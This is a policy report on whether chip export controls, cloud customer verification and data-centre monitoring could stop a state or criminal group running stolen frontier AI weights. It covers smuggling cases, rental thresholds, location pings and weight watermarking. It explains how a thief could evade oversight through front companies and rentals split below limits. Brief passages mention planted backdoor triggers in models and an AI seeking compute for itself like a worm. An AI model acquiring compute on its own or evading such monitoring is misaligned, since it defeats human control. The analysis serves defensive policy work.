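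Export controls are harder to apply to chips already in place. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too, but it also said that this guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

### How much compute China has

Zakaria estimated China's compute by adding up chips from every source. He counted them in "H100-equivalents", which compare each chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic performance with that of Nvidia's H100. The figures run to roughly the end of 2025.

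| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales before the first controls |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | Undetected smuggling |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Real performance of the chips |
| Compute used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Unknown cloud customers |
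| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

In a companion piece, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for the work it does. He too arrived at about 2.8 million. The two men didn't compare figures until they had finished, but Corvino warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts China's share lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, largely because it counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. Including smuggled chips would add two or three percentage points. The rest of Zakaria's 14% is mostly computing power abroad, which foreign governments and providers could cut off after a theft. The chips inside China,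 about 1.8 million H100-equivalents or 9% of the world total, are therefore a better guide to what a Chinese thief could count on.

H100-equivalents can be a misleading measure for a thief who mainly wants to run a model, because running one depends heavily on memory. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 could run 0.7 agents, half as many as an H200 did in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, the H20s alone could run about a million agents on a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US allowed China to buy these chips because they were weak at arithmetic, which matters more for training.

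### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia ships the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's by the central estimate, and could be as high as 6% at the extremes of the range.

Memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production. Its best chip of 2025 used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix and processors from TSMC, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory that is easier to get. Huawei intends these chips for reading requests, because producing answers depends more on fast memory. Long-running agents do a lot of both. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026, Chinese high-bandwidth memory can supply only about 240,000 of the chips better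 suited to producing answers.

If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Weaker processors would also limit Huawei by then, because its manufacturing partner can't buy the lithography machines that TSMC uses.

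China's stock of computing power can therefore grow while its share of the world total shrinks. Adding Huawei's 2026 output and 80,000 H200s to the chips already inside China gives about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But Nvidia's output alone would more than double the world total that year. The share inside China would fall from about 9% to about 6%, not counting newly smuggled chips or the output of smaller Chinese manufacturers.

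### How much gets through

Smuggling is the most disputed part of these totals. Juniewicz (2026), in *Diversion and resale*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated it in two ways. The first used export-side evidence from indictments and news reports, which alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or had disappeared by the end of 2025. Juniewicz adjusted this figure for false allegations and for undetected smuggling, with a central guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle.

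The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate is higher than Zakaria's figure but well within his range. Each method depends on a guess about activity that people are trying to hide, so the agreement between them gives only limited reassurance.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. According to Juniewicz, the indictment explicitly says that servers worth $510 million reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites,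 and Juniewicz values the missing ones at about $1.7 billion. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement on the matter in November. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Juniewicz's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

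*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes cases that American prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026 against eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In each alleged scheme, a front company bought the chips, the paperwork named a buyer who never received them, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirected the shipment. One case involved a property company in Tampa, Florida. Some of the cases also appear in Juniewicz's list, so the sums shouldn't be added together.

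Trade statistics suggest that prosecutors have found only part of the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts such suspicious trade at $11 billion or more for 2026. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server suggest AI hardware.

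Nanos and colleagues of SemiAnalysis also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. Juniewicz's central estimate was 466,000 chips through the end of 2025, with an upper bound of about 1.1 million. The SemiAnalysis figure may include much of 2026, and some of the evidence for it is available only to paying subscribers. If it is right, Zakaria's total for China is probably too low.

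### What that stock would allow a thief to do

The next table compares the computing needs worked out in earlier sections with the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. It counts a recent Nvidia chip such as the GB200 as 2.5 H100s.

| Use of the stolen model | Approximate need (H100-equivalents) | Share of the chips inside China |
|---|---|---|
| One working copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 | 16 | Less than 0.001% |
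| 30,000 agents | 25,000 | 1.4% |
| 300,000 agents | 250,000 | 14% |
| A training run of 10^26 operations in a month | 100,000 | 5.5% |
| A stock like that of xAI, an American AI developer, at the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 36% |

Export controls can't stop China from using a stolen model. Even if China's stock of chips were a tenth of the estimate, 16 suitable chips would be a trivial share of it, and running 30,000 agents would take about 14% of it. A spy agency looking for flaws in foreign software could probably get all the chips it needed without asking anyone outside the government.

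The controls could make much more difference to a national research programme. Its agents need chips for experiments as well as for reasoning, and it would be competing with American companies whose supply is growing much faster. With the same model and a quarter of its victim's chips, the programme would have about a quarter of the victim's research input. A stock of chips like xAI's at the end of 2025 would still be large, but Nvidia is adding 35 times that amount to the world total in 2026.

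### Putting the chips in one place

A company's share of a country's chips depends on what it can afford, but a government can order others to hand over their chips. If the Chinese government took a third of the chips inside China for one project, it would have about 600,000 H100-equivalents for that project, nearly as many as xAI had at the end of 2025. A determined state could therefore get closer to a leading American company's computing power than national totals alone suggest.

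The chips wouldn't all be equally useful. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) points out that Huawei's chips are spread among many developers and have high defect rates, which makes training at the largest scale harder. Smuggled Nvidia chips come without Nvidia's support. Software written for one company's chips needs changes before it runs well on another's, and China's chips come from at least a dozen designers.

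These problems matter most for a large training run, in which tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. They matter much less for running a stolen model, which is already trained. Each copy needs perhaps 16 closely connected chips, so thousands of copies, as well as small experiments, can be spread across dozens of data centres. A government could start with the servers that were easiest to take over and gather chips for a large training run later.

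Chinese AI companies already want more chips than they can get, so a project that took a third of the national stock would slow their work and disrupt services that people use every day. The project might also be hard to hide from foreign intelligence agencies. A government would probably accept these drawbacks only if it thought the stolen model could give it a decisive advantage.

### Would China rather buy or steal?

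Andrew Lohn leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On 30 April 2026 he told a commission that advises the US Congress on China that the country's incentives to steal American AI were mixed. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, argues that American companies want the most capable systems at almost any cost, while China wants its cheaper, freely available models to reach as many users as possible. China therefore has less need for the very best model.

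Beijing also distrusts foreign technology. It blocks American AI services, and at the time of Lohn's testimony it had not bought any of the chips Washington had agreed to sell. Lohn suggests that Beijing accepts near-term shortages to build up its own industry, and may fear a supplier who could cut it off in a crisis. Chinese officials also know that developers can hide triggers in a model, and research suggests that as few as 250 planted documents can be enough. Anyone who stole a model would worry that its weights contained such triggers.

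Several developments point the other way. Lohn thinks leading models have begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired software flaws, which would make the companies attractive targets even if their weights were worthless. Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars of chips past both governments' restrictions. American developers also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation.

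Lohn's account makes a theft for espionage or hacking easier to imagine than one for a crash research programme. It also implies that China's chip shortage is partly self-imposed. If stealing a model led Beijing to decide that it needed chips urgently, it could drop its import restrictions at once, and the shortage would then depend on what Washington was willing to sell.

### Russia, North Korea and criminal groups

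The January loosening applied only to China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences to export advanced chips to Russia and North Korea, and neither country has a chip designer comparable to Huawei. China could supply them with Huawei chips, but only by giving up some of its own scarce supply. Neither country therefore seems likely to have a programme with 100,000 modern accelerators in the near term, even if it had stolen a leading model.

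A small operation could run on smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 costs roughly $40,000, so the eight needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $320,000. Juniewicz says smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, which would raise the total to between $480,000 and $640,000. Reselling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, where reporters found dozens of dealers. One told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At the smuggled price, 300 B300s would cost $18 million to $24 million, which either government could afford. They could run about 900 agents, which would be a large force for hacking.

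The controls depend mainly on where a buyer is based, so a criminal group in a country where buyers need no licence can buy a server through an ordinary-looking company. Juniewicz's list even includes a student who carried six older chips into China. The cost of the hardware and the risk of attracting attention would hold back most gangs more than export law does, and many would prefer to rent.

### Arguments for and against relying on controls

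Supporters of the controls can argue that China gets much less computing for its money. It spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s in arithmetic. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought 600,000 H200s, with almost three times as much arithmetic performance. The controls on memory and lithography should have longer-lasting effects, because China can't obtain substitutes by opening another front company. If chip sales had been unrestricted since 2022, a Chinese research programme with a stolen model might be limited only by money and electricity.

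New rules can also change behaviour quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, after the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. In a few weeks, exporters and lenders may have done more to close those routes than inspectors had in years.

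One reason not to rely on export controls is weak enforcement. Lohn says BIS has been underfunded and that stopping even a small fraction of the illegal trade would justify a larger budget. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of the bureau pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. An administration can also loosen the controls after a summit, and stolen weights can't be recovered if the policy changes later, so the controls are a poor substitute for keeping the weights safe.

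The controls may also make theft more attractive. A country short of chips struggles to train a leading model but can run one fairly easily, so stolen weights are worth more to it than to a country with chips to spare. Better controls on training would widen that difference. Governments that rely on a chip shortage to hold back their rivals therefore have another reason to protect models whose theft would let those rivals skip training, the most expensive step.

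## Can cloud customer verification stop a thief from renting computing?

A thief who can't buy accelerators can rent them by the hour from a cloud company. The company keeps the machines and the customer uses them over the internet, so no chips cross a border for customs officers to inspect. Only the company can then check who the customer is and refuse service. Banks call such identity checks "know your customer", or KYC.

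### What a provider can see

A cloud provider has to bill its customers, so it holds a name and a means of payment for each account and counts the chip-hours each one uses. It can also see where a customer connects from and how much data moves in and out. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can convert chip-hours into an estimate of total arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a training run's size.

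The provider knows much less about what the chips are doing. A customer who rents whole servers installs their own software and can encrypt their files, and business customers expect the provider not to look inside. The weights file is large, but many innocent customers also have large files. Uploading a model the size of Kimi K3 over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 21 minutes, and the traffic looks the same whether the customer downloaded the model legally or stole it.

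Patterns of use give some further clues. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while agents' demand for computing tends to vary with their work. But a thief's agents would be hard to distinguish from a company's customer-service agents by their usage. Agents that attack other computers might be discovered because victims complain to the provider whose addresses the attacks came from, but agents doing AI research would attract no such complaints.

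### The 2023 proposal

When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed requiring verification for customers whose use exceeded a threshold of total computing operations. The threshold would be high enough to exempt most customers and would be revised as training became more efficient. Providers would also keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile that the government had written. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order providers to refuse a customer.

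They thought renting out computing gave governments finer control than selling chips. A provider can limit a customer's computing or switch it off at any moment, but nobody can take back a chip once it has left the country. So they opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected that under a ban, American companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

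The scheme was meant to reveal who was developing powerful new models, and Egan and Heim explicitly left large-scale inference out of scope. A thief with stolen weights has already skipped the development stage that the scheme was meant to monitor. Egan and Heim foresaw that an AI model might seek computing for itself, as a computer worm does, and wanted providers to confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. But an agent renting 16 chips would fall far below any threshold meant for large training runs.

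### What the law requires

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader check. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who bought through foreign resellers, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty relied on President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

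Members of Congress have proposed two bills to fill the gap. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the remote use of chips. The House had passed it by mid-November 2026, but it was not yet law, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The milder Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That would add little if companies already had to report it. Both bills lapse unless they become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

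The measure in force is the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, which BIS issued on instructions from the Treasury and the National Security Council. It reverses part of the bureau's earlier position. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

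The new rule still works by controlling chip exports. Exporters need a licence only if they know that a data centre will exceed the limit of 12 million TPP for customers from China and other embargoed countries, including companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster adds that the limit covers "linked" data centres that share work, and that it also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later gives Chinese companies access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes text that requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres already serving companies subject to the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

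This rule falls well short of general customer verification because it covers only large rentals by customers from particular countries. As an export rule, it also doesn't clearly cover rentals from data centres inside the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. An exemption based on purpose is hard to enforce when the provider can't see what the chips are being used for.

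Other governments haven't gone further. The European Union's AI Act regulates those who develop, supply and use AI systems, but doesn't make cloud companies check who rents their chips. Britain's 2018 network-security regulations cover cloud companies, but concern the security of their own services. In South-East Asia, governments are mostly responding to Washington. Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), while Singapore was still studying the rule in mid-November.

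### How much computing fits under a threshold

The thieves a check can reach depend on its threshold. The next table compares two kinds of limit. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule used a total of 10^26 operations to identify the largest models, while the November rule limits the computing power a data centre can provide at one time to 12 million TPP. The figures count a modern accelerator as 2.5 H100s and assume that the provider treats every rented chip as running at full speed.

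| Rental | Agents on a model like Kimi K3 | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Compared with 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H200s | About 20 | 200 years | 2% of the limit |
| 100 modern accelerators | 300 | 13 years | A third of the limit |
| 1,000 modern accelerators | 3,000 | 15 months | 3 times the limit |
| 10,000 modern accelerators | 30,000 | 46 days | 33 times the limit |
| 100,000 modern accelerators | 300,000 | 5 days | 330 times the limit |

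A criminal group with 300 agents would never trigger a check that began at 10^26 operations, and a group with 3,000 would take more than a year to trigger it. A national programme would trigger it within weeks if it rented all its computing under one name.

The November rule's limit is much tighter, at about 300 modern accelerators or 750 H200s. Even at full speed, that many chips would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit therefore suits the rule's stated aim of hindering the training of advanced models, but the same chips could run about 900 agents.

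A thief could also split the work, because copies of a finished model can run in different places. Someone who wanted 30,000 agents could spread them over about 34 unconnected data centres, each just below the limit. Arranging that many contracts would be a nuisance and would give investigators more chances to notice a connection, but no single operator would necessarily need a licence.

Goemans and colleagues want governments to look beyond how a model was trained, because extra computing can make a finished model more capable. They list cloud oversight among the remedies. But to catch a thief who already has the model, that oversight would have to cover customers who rent only a few dozen chips, including many start-ups and university laboratories.

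### A state with its own data centres

Customer verification can't stop a government from using machines it controls. Even a Chinese cloud company that carefully checked every customer's identity would hardly turn away its own government. China already has far more chips at home than it would need to run a stolen model. A country friendly to China could also offer computing on Huawei chips, whose sale doesn't involve American suppliers.

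A state would probably prefer to keep a stolen model on domestic servers anyway, because putting the weights on a foreign company's servers would risk exposing the theft or giving another intelligence service a copy.

Checks abroad could still hurt such a programme indirectly. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies remotely use the equivalent of about a million H100s in other countries. Running ordinary jobs there frees chips in China for other work. If foreign providers cut them off, the companies would have to move those jobs to China, stop them, or switch to less suitable chips, and a government project would face more competition for the domestic supply. This would be a considerable problem for a research programme that wanted a third of the country's chips, but would matter little to an espionage unit with 300 agents.

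### Front companies

A customer's name may reveal little about who is using the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation over missing chips. An operator who checked the tenant's registration would have found a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent.

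The November rule covers this arrangement because it applies to computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, and it requires overseas data centres that serve such companies to identify the end users. But an operator learns about a tenant's own customers mainly from the tenant, who may lie. Finding the real user might require contracts and bank records that only an investigator can demand.

Investigations can be so slow that a thief could complete many hacking operations before facing restrictions. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. Only in November 2026 did the department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. ABC News reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed the restrictions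 to avoid a quarrel with China.

The response was quicker once the names were public. By 24 November Malaysia's investment authority was preparing to advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies. This makes it harder for Megaspeed to operate, but a blacklist covers only the companies it names, and a determined state can register another.

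Front companies are better at hiding small rentals than large ones. Renting tens of thousands of accelerators takes a lot of money, and a new company with no known business would have trouble explaining where it got the money. An ordinary software company would be a believable customer for 16 or 100 accelerators.

### A small group with a few servers

A criminal group that rented 16 H200s at Nebius' price would pay about $86 an hour, or $63,000 a month. If the group had no known link to an embargoed country, the November rule wouldn't apply, however much computing it rented. The only obstacle would be the provider's own sign-up procedure, which may exist mostly to make sure customers pay.

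The 2024 proposal would have come closest to reaching this group, because its identity checks applied to rentals of any size. But it targeted foreign customers of American companies, so the group could have used a foreign provider, an American shell company or a stolen account.

Better checks would deter some groups. A provider could ask new customers for a video call or their company's financial statements before renting them a whole server, and could refuse them large blocks of chips until they had built up a record. These checks would take up honest customers' time. A patient thief could pass most of them by hiring a front man, but criminals in a hurry would find that harder.

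### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

An identity requirement can cause all of a company's customers to lose access to a product if the company hasn't prepared for it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

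Anthropic ran its own models on servers it controlled, so it could see much more of its users' activity than a company that only rents out chips. It still couldn't sort users as the directive required, because an account may belong to a business whose employees come from many countries, and an email address or payment card doesn't establish citizenship. The directive also fit poorly with the bureau's earlier view, described by Wiley, that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it.

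This is weaker evidence against checks on people who rent chips, because nationality is unusually hard to verify and the requirement came without the months of preparation that a normal rule allows. Companies that rent out accelerators in bulk also have fewer customers, who sign larger contracts and can wait a few days for approval. The November rule concerns a customer's headquarters and owners, which company registers often record, and gives existing services 90 days.

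The shutdown suggests what would happen if a government discovered a theft and told providers to exclude a broad class of suspects the same night. A provider that had verified its customers in advance could narrow the search, while one with poor records would have to choose between cutting off everyone and letting the thief continue.

### Privacy, cost and the value of a trail

Egan and Heim argue that their scheme needn't sacrifice privacy, because providers already collect usage figures for billing. This is convincing for data on how much computing customers use, but less so for data on who they are. If every foreign customer had to submit a passport or ownership documents, providers would hold new sensitive records that hackers would want, and foreign companies might worry about what American agencies could learn from them. Checking what the computing is used for would be more intrusive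 still, since a provider would have to inspect the software and data of customers who had done nothing suspicious.

The economic cost falls heavily on countries that host data centres. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the new rule may threaten projects that depend on Chinese demand. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) says the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Host governments therefore have a reason to enforce the rule lightly. To counter this, the Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

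Checks that a thief can evade may still be worth having. A front company costs money and involves people who might talk. It also leaves invoices, connection records and bank transfers, which investigators can compare with the date of a theft or the addresses used in an attack. These records would be most useful if the developer knew its weights had been stolen, but it might not know if a capable state had taken them.

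Cutting off a customer also stops a thief only temporarily if the thief has kept a copy of the weights and can open an account with another provider. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to work together against evasion, and they ask the government to explain what information competitors can share without breaking antitrust law.

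## Can data-centre oversight detect or stop a stolen model?

Cloud companies can check only their own customers, so they would miss a thief who owns chips or borrows them from a friendly government. Data-centre oversight instead monitors the chips themselves, including where they are, how much electricity they use and what kind of work they do. Some methods need little more than a list of serial numbers. The most ambitious would make chips stop working unless an authority kept renewing their licences.

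### Lists of chips and sites

A chip register would record the serial number, owner and address of every advanced accelerator, and sellers would update it after each sale. The 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests an international register of this kind. With a matching list of data centres, inspectors would know where to look.

If investigators suspected a company of running a stolen model, they could use the register to see how many chips the company officially had and estimate how many agents those chips could run. But they could not learn from it what software the chips were running, and they would miss any chips that had been quietly moved, such as the GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites.

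The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, says Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Companies can keep better track of their own hardware. Alphabet reportedly tracks its in-house AI chips across all its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

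### Timing a chip's answer

The leading way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message, or "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip that answers within t milliseconds is at most about 100 × t kilometres away. A chip in Singapore could answer a server there in a millisecond or so. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds.

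According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a location measured by timing a chip's replies to pings is much harder to fake than one from satellite navigation. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer, because they can't speed up the signal. The paper recommends combining pings with a central chip register, so that regulators know where each chip ought to be.

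Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared pings with other forms of geolocation, inventory software, and in-person, postal and video inspections. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that only pings and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In all of the more than 10 million scenarios simulated, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

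Pings still have serious limits. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, enough to identify a country but often not a building (reported in Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). A well-resourced attacker might also fake a chip's location, for example by extracting its secret key and having a machine in Singapore answer for it. A state that can steal well-guarded weights might be able to do this.

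Even an accurate location reveals little about whether a chip is running a stolen model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The problem is greater inside China, where an H20 that a Chinese company bought legally would be in its expected location even if it were running a stolen model. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, but CSET's findings make that harder to believe.

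### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to making some form of location check compulsory. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips are tracked after export, through location checks or inventories. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He had not publicly supported the measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that Congress has passed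 a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The act was not yet law on 4 December.

The Chip Security Act may not introduce location pings. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among about four options, one of which is periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text doesn't require the audits to be random, so an owner could move hardware before the auditors arrived. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would then apply to chips that are exported or transferred, but not to those that stay where they are in foreign data centres.

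In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips.

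On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out accelerators ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Epoch AI expects the company to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s that year, or roughly 9 million chips if each is worth 2.5 H100s.

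Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained what will happen to operators who refuse. Voltgrid News reports that the signed reports the software relies on work only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors. The H20s and H200s that China bought legally are from an older generation.

### Satellites and electricity

Analysts can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Satellite photographs show construction, electrical substations and rooftop cooling equipment. From the amount of cooling, analysts can roughly estimate how much power the chips inside use. Epoch AI already tracks some of the largest sites this way.

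A small operation would use too little power to stand out. Each accelerator uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, so 16 would use about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight electric kettles. A programme with 10,000 accelerators would use about 15 megawatts, but it could spread them over 34 sites that each drew about as much as a large supermarket. A site would be hard to miss only if a thief put something like 100,000 accelerators there, using about 150 megawatts.

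A government that moves a stolen model into an existing data centre doesn't have to build anything. Analysts would probably have seen the site before the theft, and its chips were already in use. Satellite images are therefore more useful for estimating how much computing power a suspect state could use than for revealing that it has begun to use a stolen model.

### Telling training from inference

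Large training runs stand out because thousands of chips have to work in sync. Each chip uses its share of the examples to calculate corrections to the weights, then exchanges results with the others before the next round. This creates weeks of heavy traffic inside the data centre, with little to or from the outside. Electricity use can also rise and fall regularly as the chips calculate and pause together. Someone with records of network traffic and power use could recognise these patterns without reading the owner's data.

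A model in use produces no such pattern. Each copy of a model like Kimi K3 needs perhaps 16 chips and works independently, so 1,000 copies look like 1,000 small jobs. Generating text also tends to strain the chips' memory more than their arithmetic circuits. These clues might identify the work as inference, but they wouldn't show who owned the weights. A stolen copy performs the same calculations as the original, and a lawful model of similar design performs very similar ones.

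In principle, a monitor who knew a stolen model's exact design might recognise it by how it used memory and divided work among chips. But the developer would have to hand over that design, which it guards closely, and a thief could obscure the pattern by running other jobs on the same machines.

Automated research makes computing workloads even harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones, and generating those attempts can take up much of the computing. A thief could improve a stolen model this way while running thousands of small experiments, and might not start anything that looked like a conventional large training run until it was time to train a full successor, when the stolen model might already have done most of its research.

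In US regulation, workload classification is still only a proposal. A 2024 plan to make cloud companies report some foreigners' large training runs came closest, but it never took effect. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the Chip Security Act left telemetry (data that chips send back about their own operation) to a later feasibility study.

### Recognising stolen weights

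A developer could mark its weights in advance. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a short code in a language model by slightly changing some of its weights. The code can record which data centre held a copy and when, so a recovered copy could show where it was stolen. The code was quick to add and remained fully readable after light fine-tuning. They considered it the most attractive of the three defences they studied.

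They marked only one layer of the model, however, and didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark. A thief might also damage it by accident. The same paper shows that attackers could compress weights much further than developers normally do, smuggle out the smaller file and repair the model with more training. In one experiment, that repair used several hundred times as much text as the fine-tuning that the watermark survived.

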